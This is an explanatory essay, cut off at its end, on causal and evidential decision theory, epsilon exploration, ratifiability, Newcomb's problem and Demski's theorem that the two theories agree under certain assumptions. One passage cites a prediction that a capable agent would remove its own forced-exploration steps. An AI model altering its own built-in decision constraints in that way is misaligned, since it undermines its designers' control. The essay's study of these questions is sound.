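# Epsilon Exploration and the Comparison of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory

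## Two decision theories and the problem of actions with probability zero

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, but philosophers disagree about how to calculate expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it takes the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by what it would bring about. The two values are usually the same, but philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which one to follow when they differ.

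If an agent is certain that it will not take some action, EDT cannot assign that action a value, because the calculation divides by zero. This complicates comparing the two theories, so in 2017 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared them only among agents that take every action with at least some small probability, epsilon. Researchers call this forced randomness epsilon exploration.

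### Expected utility with and without causes

An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and 1 if she has; failing is worth −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, so the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, even though not studying has the higher utility whether she passes or fails.

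The 90% and the 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If 50 of 100 students study, and 45 of those 50 pass, the probability of passing given studying is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

Studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one, so the example does not distinguish the two theories. Separating evidence from cause requires a diagram. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point into it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables. If the arrows also represent causation, the net is a causal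 diagram.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a diagram with three nodes, which for present purposes are a hidden state S, the agent's action A, and the utility U that results. Arrows run from S to A, from S to U, and from A to U. There are two ways to suppose that A takes the value a. Conditioning treats the action as a piece of news, and the agent revises its opinion of S in the light of it. Intervention, written do(A=a), deletes the arrow from S to A and sets A to a by hand, so the agent's opinion of S stays where it was. Summing over the possible hidden states s, the two theories are:

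EDT: edt(a) = E(U | A=a) = Σ P(s | a) × E(U | s, a)

CDT: cdt(a) = E(U | do(A=a)) = Σ P(s) × E(U | s, a)

The only difference is the weight on each hidden state, P(s | a) in one line and P(s) in the other. Subtracting gives

edt(a) − cdt(a) = Σ [P(s | a) − P(s)] × E(U | s, a)

and this is zero unless the action is evidence about S. It is also zero if the agent has already observed S, since there is then nothing left for the action to reveal. Demski (2017), in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, draws the consequence that any argument for one theory over the other has to rely on a cause of the action that the agent cannot see.

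Everitt and colleagues work through a case of this kind. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent, who may be infected, can pet a kitten or refrain. Petting has a utility of 1 and the illness has a utility of −10. Half the population has the parasite; 80% of the infected would pet the kitten, and 20% of the healthy would. The chance of infection is 80% given petting and 20% given refraining, so edt(pet) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and edt(refrain) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2. An EDT agent therefore refrains. The chance of infection is 50% under either intervention, so cdt(pet) = −4 and cdt(refrain) = −5, and a CDT agent pets the kitten. Most people side with CDT in this case, because refraining does not cure the infection.

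### Newcomb's problem

Intuitions are much less settled in Newcomb's problem, the case that started the argument. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

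| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 95% of the time and that utility equals money. Then edt(one-box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and edt(two-box) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so the EDT agent takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

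For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. The choice cannot affect p, because the predictor has already acted. This gives cdt(one-box) = 1,000,000p and cdt(two-box) = 1,000,000p + 1,000. So the CDT agent takes both boxes, whatever p is and however accurate the predictor is.

One-boxers argue that the only aim in the problem is to get money, and nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whether it was full or empty. An agent who knows this can follow the advice without hearing it. Schwarz gives the two-boxers' reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by booking business class. On this view, one-boxers leave richer because they were offered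 a better pair of options.

The two theories disagree about whether being good news counts in favour of a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", and a two-boxer sees leaving the $1,000 behind in the same way. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of the 931 respondents favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and nearly half favoured neither.

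### An action the agent is sure it will not take

All of these evidential calculations assumed that the agent might take either action. The ratio formula for conditional probability requires P(A) to be above zero, a condition Hájek includes in the formula in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. If P(A=a) = 0, then the probability of "A=a and B" is also zero, so P(B | A=a) is 0/0. The expectation E(U | A=a) is an average weighted by such probabilities, so it is undefined too.

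An agent that is still deciding could already be certain what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An accurate enough description of that world gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent takes, and the agent may be able to work this out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that standard Bayesian probability gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own source code should know its own output.

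Some philosophers would avoid the problem by limiting what an agent may believe while it deliberates. Wlodek Rabinowicz formulated one version of this view, on which an agent never assigns probability one or zero to its options. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, rejects even that as too strong. A more drastic version forbids an agent from assigning any probabilities to its own options. Hájek argues against it at length, and it would not rescue the ratio formula, which needs a denominator that is both defined and nonzero. Everitt and colleagues stipulate that the agent's model gives every action some positive probability, and they admit that this fits awkwardly with their other assumption, that the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

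The five-and-ten problem illustrates the trouble most easily. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Then edt($5) = 5, and edt($10) is undefined. If the agent's procedure has to assign edt($10) a value, the laws of probability don't constrain the choice. Suppose it assigns 0. The agent then takes the $5 because 5 is greater than 0, which makes its certainty correct. Because it never takes the $10, it never finds out that the 0 was wrong.

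Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that uses no probabilities can fall into the same trap. Their agent is a program that can refer to its own code and that of its surroundings. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If this had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The statement would then be true, because taking the $5 does yield $5, and in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. The program can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. So the statement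 does have a proof, and given enough time to search, the program always takes the $5.

In the probabilistic version the trap is fragile. Taylor (2018), in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, observes that as soon as the agent gives any probability at all to taking the $10, its estimate becomes exactly right. With a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of "takes the $10 and gets $10" is also one in a thousand, the ratio is 1, and edt($10) = 10. (The conditional oracles of the title are Taylor's device for exploiting this fragility.)

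The source of the small probability matters, though. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes the $10 only when a ray has struck it, that the chance of a strike is one in a million, and that a damaged agent must pay $8 for a reset. Now edt($10) is well defined, but it equals 10 − 8 = 2, so the agent takes the $5 again. In the three-node diagram, the ray is the hidden state S, a cause of both the action and the payoff. A CDT agent would still give the ray a probability of one in a million, so it would value the $10 at almost exactly $10. The small probability removes the division by zero but introduces a spurious correlation between taking the $10 and paying for a reset.

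### Why CDT has no such gap

The formula for cdt(a) does not divide by the probability of a. Intervention deletes the table of action probabilities, and the payoff then comes from the table for U, which has a row for every action, even those the agent would never take. In the five-and-ten problem, the row for taking the $10 lists a payoff of $10, so cdt($10) = 10 even if the agent is certain to take the $5.

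An EDT agent uses only the joint distribution, which is the product of the tables. If the agent never takes the $10, every entry in the row for taking it is multiplied by zero, so the joint distribution contains no information about what the $10 would yield. Two diagrams that differ only in that row therefore have the same joint distribution, and EDT, unlike CDT, cannot distinguish them.

CDT has a real advantage here because it always yields a definite number, but someone has to supply the row. Taylor also points out that the CDT agent's hypothetical is peculiar, because if a deterministic agent always takes the $10, a world in which it takes the $5 is one where a physical law has failed, and that failure could have consequences besides the choice of banknote.

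EDT's missing value makes the two theories hard to compare. One could count it against EDT, but that verdict would depend on a gap in the definition of conditional probability and would not address the older dispute about evidence and causes. Demski instead considers only agents for which both theories' values are defined, on the ground that a fair comparison needs a problem both theories can handle. Demski concedes that only EDT needs this restriction.

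The restriction uses mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the available actions from which the agent draws at random. In a causal diagram, a decision node D represents the mixed strategy, and an arrow runs from D to the action node A. The rare action then comes from the agent's own random draw and doesn't require a cosmic ray. Under Demski's rules, an agent may give an action more than the minimum probability only if that action has the highest expectation. With a minimum of 1% in the five-and-ten problem, an agent inclined to take the $5 must still take the $10 one time in a hundred, so edt($10) = 10, and the rules then forbid it to give the $5 more than 1%. It therefore takes the $10 in 99 cases out of 100 and collects $9.95 on average. The false belief is no longer self-confirming, but the restriction costs the agent five cents on average and excludes the agent that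 always takes the $10.

The exploration constraint requires every available action to have probability at least epsilon, for some small positive number epsilon. Does this constraint make it possible to test EDT, or does it change what is being tested?

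## The case for comparing both theories under forced exploration

Demski's argument for the exploration constraint starts from the premise that a fair comparison gives both theories the same problem. EDT needs each available action to have positive probability, so the problem must be one in which the agent might take any of them.

Demski insists on using the same problem for both theories because people in informal discussions often give the CDT agent a causal diagram and the EDT agent a probability distribution, without checking that the distribution could come from the diagram. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent gets a physical story in which the predictor studied some facts about the agent yesterday, and nothing the agent does today can change what is in the box. The EDT agent gets the figure of 95%, which need not follow from that story. If the agent already knows the facts that the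 predictor studied, it may learn nothing more about the prediction from its choice, and an EDT agent would then take both boxes. Demski therefore writes each problem as a single Bayes net and gives it to both agents.

However, EDT's need for positive probabilities supports only a weaker requirement than the exploration constraint. A probability of one in a trillion would be enough to define edt(a), whatever its source. The constraint also sets a fixed minimum probability and usually specifies a source of randomness.

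The argument also limits what the comparison can establish, because comparing the theories in cases both can handle is a good way to find out which does better there, but a poor way to choose a theory for other cases. Demski accepts this, and concedes in a later post that the argument should not persuade anyone who prefers CDT because it can handle actions with probability zero. By late 2019 Demski had also argued that a theory of rational choice should cover as many cases as it can, which favours CDT, and had become less willing to appeal to epsilon exploration.

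### What makes a comparison fair

So far, "fair" has meant that both theories get the same problem and have values for every action in it. People also call a problem fair if it doesn't punish agents for how they reason. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT order from a five-star menu, while guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but that isn't evidence for CDT.

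Demski has proposed a condition to exclude such cases for agents that face a long series of similar decisions. If two agents take each action as often as each other in the long run, they must get the same average payoff from each action. An action must also have the same payoff whether the agent chose it or exploration forced it.

That last requirement is needed because an environment can punish forced exploration itself. *Musings on Exploration* discusses a problem called Troll Bridge, in which staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing a bridge is worth 1. If the agent crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that never explores could cross safely. The post calls the problem unfair because one could set a similar trap for almost any agent that experiments. Forced exploration therefore ensures that both theories have values, but it also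 exposes both to a kind of unfairness they would not otherwise face.

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is like the dinner. Two-boxers say the predictor rewards irrationality by enriching people disposed to leave money behind. One-boxers answer that the predictor responds only to the choice, and anyone can choose to take one box. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed a third theory called functional decision theory, count a dilemma as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If evidential dependence is enough, Newcomb's problem is fair, because the contents of the opaque box are correlated with the choice. A CDT advocate will say it is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Applying the test therefore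 raises the same disagreement between EDT and CDT that it was supposed to help settle.

Counting the winnings doesn't settle it either. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the CDT agents get richer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. The EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, since that bet wins more and loses less. The CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 dollars per game on average, while the EDT agent loses the same amount.

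Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replies that one should compare only agents who have the same information when they choose. Among agents who know that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox collect $2 and those who bet on the Yankees collect $1. By this standard, one-boxers also do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz would instead group agents by the facts outside their control. Among agents whose opaque boxes are full, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among agents whose opaque boxes are empty. Schwarz admits he has no argument for this grouping that Ahmed would have to accept, and says that Ahmed has none for his.

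Caspar Oesterheld argues in a post on the lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT that there is no agreed way to measure which theory does better, even on a single problem. He thinks choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory, since each plausible measure corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is any fact about which theory is better, comparing the dispute to arguments about the best programming language. The lack of an agreed metric doesn't establish that there is no such fact, because comparing average winnings is only one way to argue for a theory.

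Forced exploration does not supply a metric for judging which theory does better. Causal and evidential decision theorists could both require every agent to take each action at least 1% of the time and still disagree about which agents to compare. Demski's theorem avoids this problem by giving conditions under which the two theories allow the same choices, so neither does better than the other.

### Four ways to keep probabilities above zero

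Suppose that an agent can take $10, $6 or nothing, and that each action must have a probability of at least 1%. One way to arrange this is a random override, which 3% of the time replaces the agent's pick with one of the three actions, chosen with equal probability. An agent that picks the $10 then takes it 98% of the time and each of the other actions 1% of the time.

Demski's 2017 post instead lets the agent choose the whole probability distribution, subject to a lower bound of 1% on each action. The result here is again 98%, 1% and 1%, since only the best action may exceed the minimum. The two arrangements differ when actions tie. In rock-paper-scissors against a good predictor, the agent does best by making each throw equally likely, which the lower bound allows. Under the override, an agent that settles on rock plays rock 98% of the time, and a good predictor will beat it.

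Under the epsilon-chicken rule, which needs no randomiser, the agent takes any action to which it gives a probability below epsilon. The rule comes from work on agents that reason by proof, like the program that reasons its way to taking the $5. Vladimir Nesov suggested that, before considering the consequences of its actions, such a program should search for a proof that it will not take a given action, and take that action immediately if it finds one. Taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false, so a program whose proofs are reliable will never find such a proof and never have to act on this rule. A reply to *Musings on Exploration* makes this point and adds that the program itself cannot know it.

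When the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, it sometimes has to carry out the threat. Suppose its probability for taking the $6 falls to 0.9%. The rule then makes it take the $6 for certain, so 0.9% was far too low. If its probability is 1.1%, the rule does not apply and the agent takes the $10, so 1.1% was too high. No estimate is exactly right on a single occasion. Demski considers agents whose estimates come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own output, and improves them as it runs for longer. Over many decisions, such an agent cannot predict its own exploration much better than by giving it a probability of epsilon. The exploration looks random to the agent, although it follows a fixed procedure.

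Finally, one could require only that the agent have a positive credence in each action, meaning that its own probability of taking that action is above zero. Nothing forces it to take the unlikely actions. The fair-comparison argument requires only this version, and the agent loses nothing under it. But it is hard to explain why an agent should be uncertain about its own choice.

One of the two reasons Demski suggests is non-dogmatism, the principle that an agent should never give probability zero to a possibility that it has not logically refuted. An agent that reasons soundly and follows Nesov's chicken rule can never prove that it will not take an action. It therefore can't refute any of its options, so non-dogmatism requires it to give each one a positive probability. This argument relies on the chicken rule, because without it non-dogmatism would allow a deterministic agent that had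 worked out its own choice to give the other actions probability zero.

Demski's other reason is that agents should have at least the subjective illusion of freedom, and so should regard every option as something they might do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi similarly requires a deliberating agent to treat each option as a serious possibility, but allows a serious possibility to have probability zero. A dart will land on some exact point of the board, even though each point has probability zero. An agent may therefore feel free to take an action but still give it probability zero, which would leave edt(a) undefined.

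An agent may also lose her uncertainty about her choice before she makes it. Schwarz points out in *A dutch book against CDT?* that people begin deliberating with beliefs about their choice that come partly from the past. A gambling addict deciding whether to gamble may know that she has often given in. But by the end of deliberation, a rational agent who knows that she is rational will expect to do whatever she thinks is right. If she becomes certain of it, EDT can no longer assign values to the alternatives when she makes the choice.

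### Whether an agent can predict what it is deciding

Requiring positive credence also assumes that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own actions. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a long dispute about whether someone can assign a probability to taking an action while treating it as a live option. Joyce and Hájek think this is possible, but Spohn and Levi don't.

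Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines two of Spohn's and Levi's arguments. One starts from the idea that a person's probability for something is tied to the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a woman is choosing between two films and would pay $3 to see the first instead of the second. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $5 and pays $10 if she sees the second film. She should buy it and see the second film, because she gains $5 on the bet and gives up $3 of enjoyment. If the ticket instead costs 50 cents and pays $1, the odds are the same, but she should refuse, because a gain of 50 cents doesn't make up for seeing the worse film. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the prize and on how much she likes each film, so we can't infer from it any probability that she will see the second one.

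The other argument is that probabilities for one's own actions would be useless, because a person choosing between actions takes the one she likes best, however likely she thought she was to take it. This is persuasive for CDT, which doesn't use these probabilities, but less so for EDT, which needs them to value any option unless one treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio.

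A physical randomiser avoids part of this difficulty. Once an agent has settled on a mixed strategy, it can assign a 1% chance to taking the $6 just as it assigns a one-in-six chance to rolling a four, because it isn't deliberating about the roll. But Demski's theorem also assumes that the agent knows which mixed strategy it will choose while it is choosing, and Spohn and Levi would object to that too.

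Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, replies that Levi relies on a mistaken model of how to measure belief. Joyce adds that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, and that any plausible account of agency needs them, because they help to cause what she does. In the film example, the $10 ticket changes which film the woman will see, so it is a bad measure of what she believed beforehand, but she may still have had a belief. Hájek rejects the betting argument too, and proposes several uses for probabilities of one's own actions.

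Predicting still differs from deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with a chip in her brain that lets neuroscientists control her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts the walk without having decided to take it. The example is a good reason to distinguish predicting from deciding, but it doesn't show that nobody can do both at once about the same action, which is the stronger claim Spohn and Levi need.

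Askell considers a weaker thesis that would suit Demski better: a free agent's action may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she uses no randomness. An agent that follows the chicken rule is somewhat like this when it predicts its own actions. It assigns them probabilities, but if it became certain that it would avoid one of them, it would make that prediction false.

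### The cost of exploring

Another objection to the versions that force an agent to act on its small probabilities is that neither theory ever recommends mixing a better action with a worse one. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the value of the best action. Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that standard expected utility theory permits an agent to randomise only between options that it values equally, and even then never requires it. An agent that has to explore will also want to ignore the draw if it selects the $6, because it would rather take the $10. The constraint must therefore bind the agent after the draw as well as before it.

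*Musings on Exploration* similarly complains that an agent with exploration steps maximises expected utility but suddenly stops doing so when it explores. It is odd to test two theories on agents that take actions that are mistakes under both.

One reply is that the constraint limits what the agent can do. If every available mixed strategy gives each action at least 1%, then giving 98% to taking the $10 is the agent's best option, and it makes no mistake by either theory's standard. Demski also stresses that CDT and EDT are standards for judging choices, and that people expect them to give good advice even to agents who don't follow them. An agent that can't reliably carry out its choice can still ask which action is best.

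Exploration also reduces the agent's utility in the same way under both theories. The loss is at most epsilon times the utility gap between the best action and each inferior one, added up over the inferior actions. If three actions pay $10, $6 and nothing, and epsilon is 1%, the agent loses 0.01 × $4 + 0.01 × $10 = $0.14 on average.

But the two theories can disagree about how large the cost is, because each uses its own expectations to measure the gap. The earlier figures for Newcomb's problem show this if the predictor is 95% accurate even about the agent's random choices. A CDT agent that has to take one box 1% of the time expects to lose 1% of $1,000, which is $10. An EDT agent that has to take both boxes 1% of the time expects to lose 1% of $899,000, which is $8,990. With epsilon at one in a million, the expected costs fall to a tenth of a cent for the CDT agent and about 90 cents for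 the EDT agent.

No single epsilon keeps the loss from exploration small in every problem, because the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal as an example of an action an agent should not try at random, and predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration steps. Someone replying to the post doubts this, since an agent that recognised exploration as useful would have a reason to keep it. Someone comparing the theories on paper can choose a small enough epsilon for each problem, but an agent that has to learn what its actions do gets less evidence about the rare ones as epsilon shrinks.

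## When the two theories agree, and what the exploration constraint contributes

Demski's theorem concerns an agent that chooses a mixed strategy and knows which one it has chosen. Under four assumptions, EDT and CDT permit such an agent exactly the same strategies. The exploration constraint is one of these assumptions, but it contributes less to the result than one might expect.

### The theorem and its proof

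Both theories use the same Bayes net, in which an arrow runs from the decision node D to the action node A. Every available strategy gives each action a probability of at least epsilon. The agent knows the value of D when it evaluates its actions. This is Demski's version of ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best to an agent who knows it has made that choice. D is the only parent of A, so only the strategy and a random draw determine which action occurs. Demski calls this assumption implementability. Any other variables that depend on the draw must come after it in the diagram.

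As in the five-and-ten example, the agent may pick any strategy that gives more than the minimum probability only to actions with the highest expected utility. An EDT agent uses edt(a) as the expected utility of action a, and a CDT agent uses cdt(a).

Suppose the agent knows that D has the value d. Let s be a complete description of everything the action does not influence, including the strategy and whatever caused it. The two expectations are then:

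edt(a) = Σ P(s | a, d) × E(U | s, a)

cdt(a) = Σ P(s | d) × E(U | s, a)

The term E(U | s, a) is the same in both lines, because intervening on A removes A's own table but not the tables for its effects. The two lines can therefore differ only in their weights. In a Bayes net, once we know the values of a variable's parents, the variable gives no further evidence about anything it does not influence. The only parent of A is D, so P(s | a, d) = P(s | d). The weights are therefore equal, and edt(a) = cdt(a) for every action.

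In the usual terminology, D screens A off from everything upstream. Similarly, someone who watches a die land on six can learn something about the workshop that made it, but not if they already know exactly how the die is loaded.

Both agents apply the same rule to the same numbers, so any strategy that satisfies the rule for one satisfies it for the other, which completes the proof. Epsilon is needed only to ensure that the strategy d never gives action a zero probability, which would leave P(s | a, d) undefined.

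### Newcomb's problem with exploration in force

In Newcomb's problem, exploration does little if the agent doesn't know its own strategy. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and an earlier brain state fixes the agent's strategy, which is to take one box with probability either 0.99 or 0.01. The predictor reads the brain state and puts the million in the opaque box only if the probability is 0.99. The agent gives each strategy a credence of 0.5.

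The agent's overall probability of taking one box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Given that it takes one box, the probability that it has the 0.99 strategy is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. So edt(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and edt(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Intervening on the action leaves the probability of the million at 0.5, so cdt(one-box) = 500,000 and cdt(two-box) = 501,000. EDT therefore favors one box and CDT favors two, even though the agent explores and all four values are well defined.

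Now let the agent know its strategy, and so know whether the million is there.

| What the agent knows about its strategy | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes | CDT: one box | CDT: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| It takes one box with probability 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It takes one box with probability 0.01 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

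Both theories now prefer two-boxing by $1,000, whichever strategy the agent discovers it has. The 0.99 strategy breaks the rule because it gives almost all its probability to the worse action. Only the 0.01 strategy is stable, and an agent that follows it collects $990 on average.

Epsilon was the same before and after the agent learned its strategy, so epsilon cannot have produced the agreement. Self-knowledge produced it, with the help of a random draw that the predictor could not foresee. (If the predictor could foresee the draw, the action would still be evidence about the million.)

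Epsilon is still needed to keep the terms defined, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, shows why self-knowledge makes this difficult. Consider an agent who knows that she will think the problem over and then maximise causal expected utility, and who also knows how she will break ties. Skyrms proves that she must already be certain of choosing an option that will still look best once she has chosen it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing qualifies, so she gives one-boxing a probability of zero and edt(one-box) is undefined. EDT can therefore never be both well defined and in conflict with CDT for such an agent in this problem. Forced exploration lets the agent know her strategy and still have a value for edt(one-box). Demski suggests in a note to the post that exploration may not be critical to the result, since any positive probability would do.

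### Ranking actions or ranking strategies

Although the agent chooses a strategy, the rule compares actions, and the theorem would not hold if the rule compared strategies directly. Suppose again that the agent in the example does not know its strategy. Conditioning on the 0.99 strategy makes the million certain, which gives an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,010. Conditioning on the 0.01 strategy gives 0.99 × 1,000 = $990. Intervening on D leaves the probability of the million at 0.5, so the 0.99 strategy is worth $500,010 and the 0.01 strategy is worth $500,990. EDT therefore favours one-boxing 99% of the time, while CDT favours two-boxing 99% of the time. They disagree again because the brain state causes the strategy, and nothing the agent knows screens the strategy off from the brain state.

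Demski argues that ratifiability leaves EDT unable to rank strategies. An agent that knows its strategy gives every other strategy a probability of zero, so conditioning on one would mean dividing by zero, the problem that exploration removed for actions. Demski therefore considers it natural to rank actions under ratifiability, but admits in a footnote that this reasoning is "much too fast".

That inference is hasty, because one could force exploration among strategies as well. If the brain state still influenced which strategy the agent got, the strategy would still be evidence about the million, and EDT and CDT would disagree about which strategy is best. If the agent instead drew its strategy at random from a known distribution, the two theories would agree about strategies but could still disagree about which distribution is best. Wherever the random draw occurs, the theories can differ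 about an earlier choice. The theorem shows that EDT and CDT agree about actions when the agent knows its strategy. It gives no reason to think that they would agree about what kind of agent to be, or about which strategy to adopt if the agent could still be unsure of its own.

### Approximate self-knowledge

Few agents know their own probabilities exactly, so Demski also gives an approximate version. For each action, the agent compares the logarithm of the probability a strategy gives it with the logarithm of the probability its actual strategy gives it. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance for any action, the agent must give that strategy zero probability. With a tolerance of 0.01, an agent that takes some action half the time must be certain that its probability of doing so lies between about 49.5% and 50.5%. Taking the action can then only slightly favour one candidate strategy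 over another, so it is weak evidence about anything upstream of the strategy. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, so does the difference between edt(a) and cdt(a).

Demski also replaces strict maximisation with a continuous choice rule, which changes the probabilities of actions gradually as the agent's beliefs change. A strict maximiser may instead raise an action's probability from 1% to 99% as soon as its expected utility is slightly higher than the alternative's. The continuous rule has to match maximisation only where the expectations are defined and differ by more than a small amount, and this version needs no exploration constraint. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, each continuous rule has at least one equilibrium, a strategy that the rule would select for an agent who expected to follow it. Demski claims only that one can design EDT and CDT rules with equilibria as close as one likes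 to any strategy the exact theorem permits. Other pairs of EDT and CDT rules may have equilibria that are far apart.

How precise the self-knowledge has to be depends on the stakes, because even very weak evidence about a large prize can outweigh a small certain gain. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has narrowed its probability of one-boxing to either 50.2% or 49.8%, with equal credence in each, and the predictor supplies the million only if it is 50.2%. These candidates are within the tolerance of 0.01. But edt(one-box) is 0.502 × 1,000,000 = 502,000 and edt(two-box) is 0.498 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 499,000, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. It switches to two-boxing only when the candidates are closer together than 50.05% and 49.95%.

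Another version replaces the random draw with the agent's own uncertainty. Demski calls mixed strategies an artefact of the model, since an agent in fact takes one action or another, and instead lets D stand for the agent's own probabilities for its actions. For example, Alice is playing rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who predicts her fairly well. If she expects to play rock, she fears that he will play paper, so she leans towards scissors. She then fears that he will play rock, and so on until time runs out. Her incentives keep her from being sure of her own throw, although she never tosses a coin. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, had already described a deliberator who becomes a chance device in this way, by reasoning back to even odds whenever he leans towards either option. Demski's version also requires small uncertainties about D to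 have small effects. Otherwise, the evidence an action provides might not diminish as the agent's self-knowledge improves.

### When a stable choice exists

EDT and CDT would also permit the same strategies if neither permitted any. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) gives a simple case in which no definite action is ratifiable. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose. An agent who settles on either box then has reason to think the money is in the other.

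If the agent can randomise, choosing each box with probability one half may be stable. Halpern proves that a ratifiable choice always exists if the agent has finitely many actions, the act of randomising doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, and it provides no evidence of its own. The last condition means that the agent's beliefs given a 50–50 mixture are halfway between its beliefs given red and its beliefs given blue. The proof closely follows the standard proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

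Each condition can fail. Suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise. An agent who randomises should then prefer to choose red outright, but an agent who chooses red outright should prefer blue, so no strategy is stable. The same happens if the predictor reads the agent's strategy and puts the money in the blue box whenever red has a probability of at least one half. Demski's four assumptions allow a predictor like this, so the theorem does not guarantee that either theory recommends a strategy.

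Harper calls cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that CDT makes no recommendation in them. Halpern doubts that they are so strange, since randomising takes mental effort. If randomising carries even a tiny penalty, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium, because each player would do at least as well, before subtracting the penalty, by playing the best reply to the other's most likely throw.

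Other problems have several stable choices, some much better than others. Harper discusses a game devised by Skyrms in which the agent picks one of three shells after a very good predictor has placed money under them.

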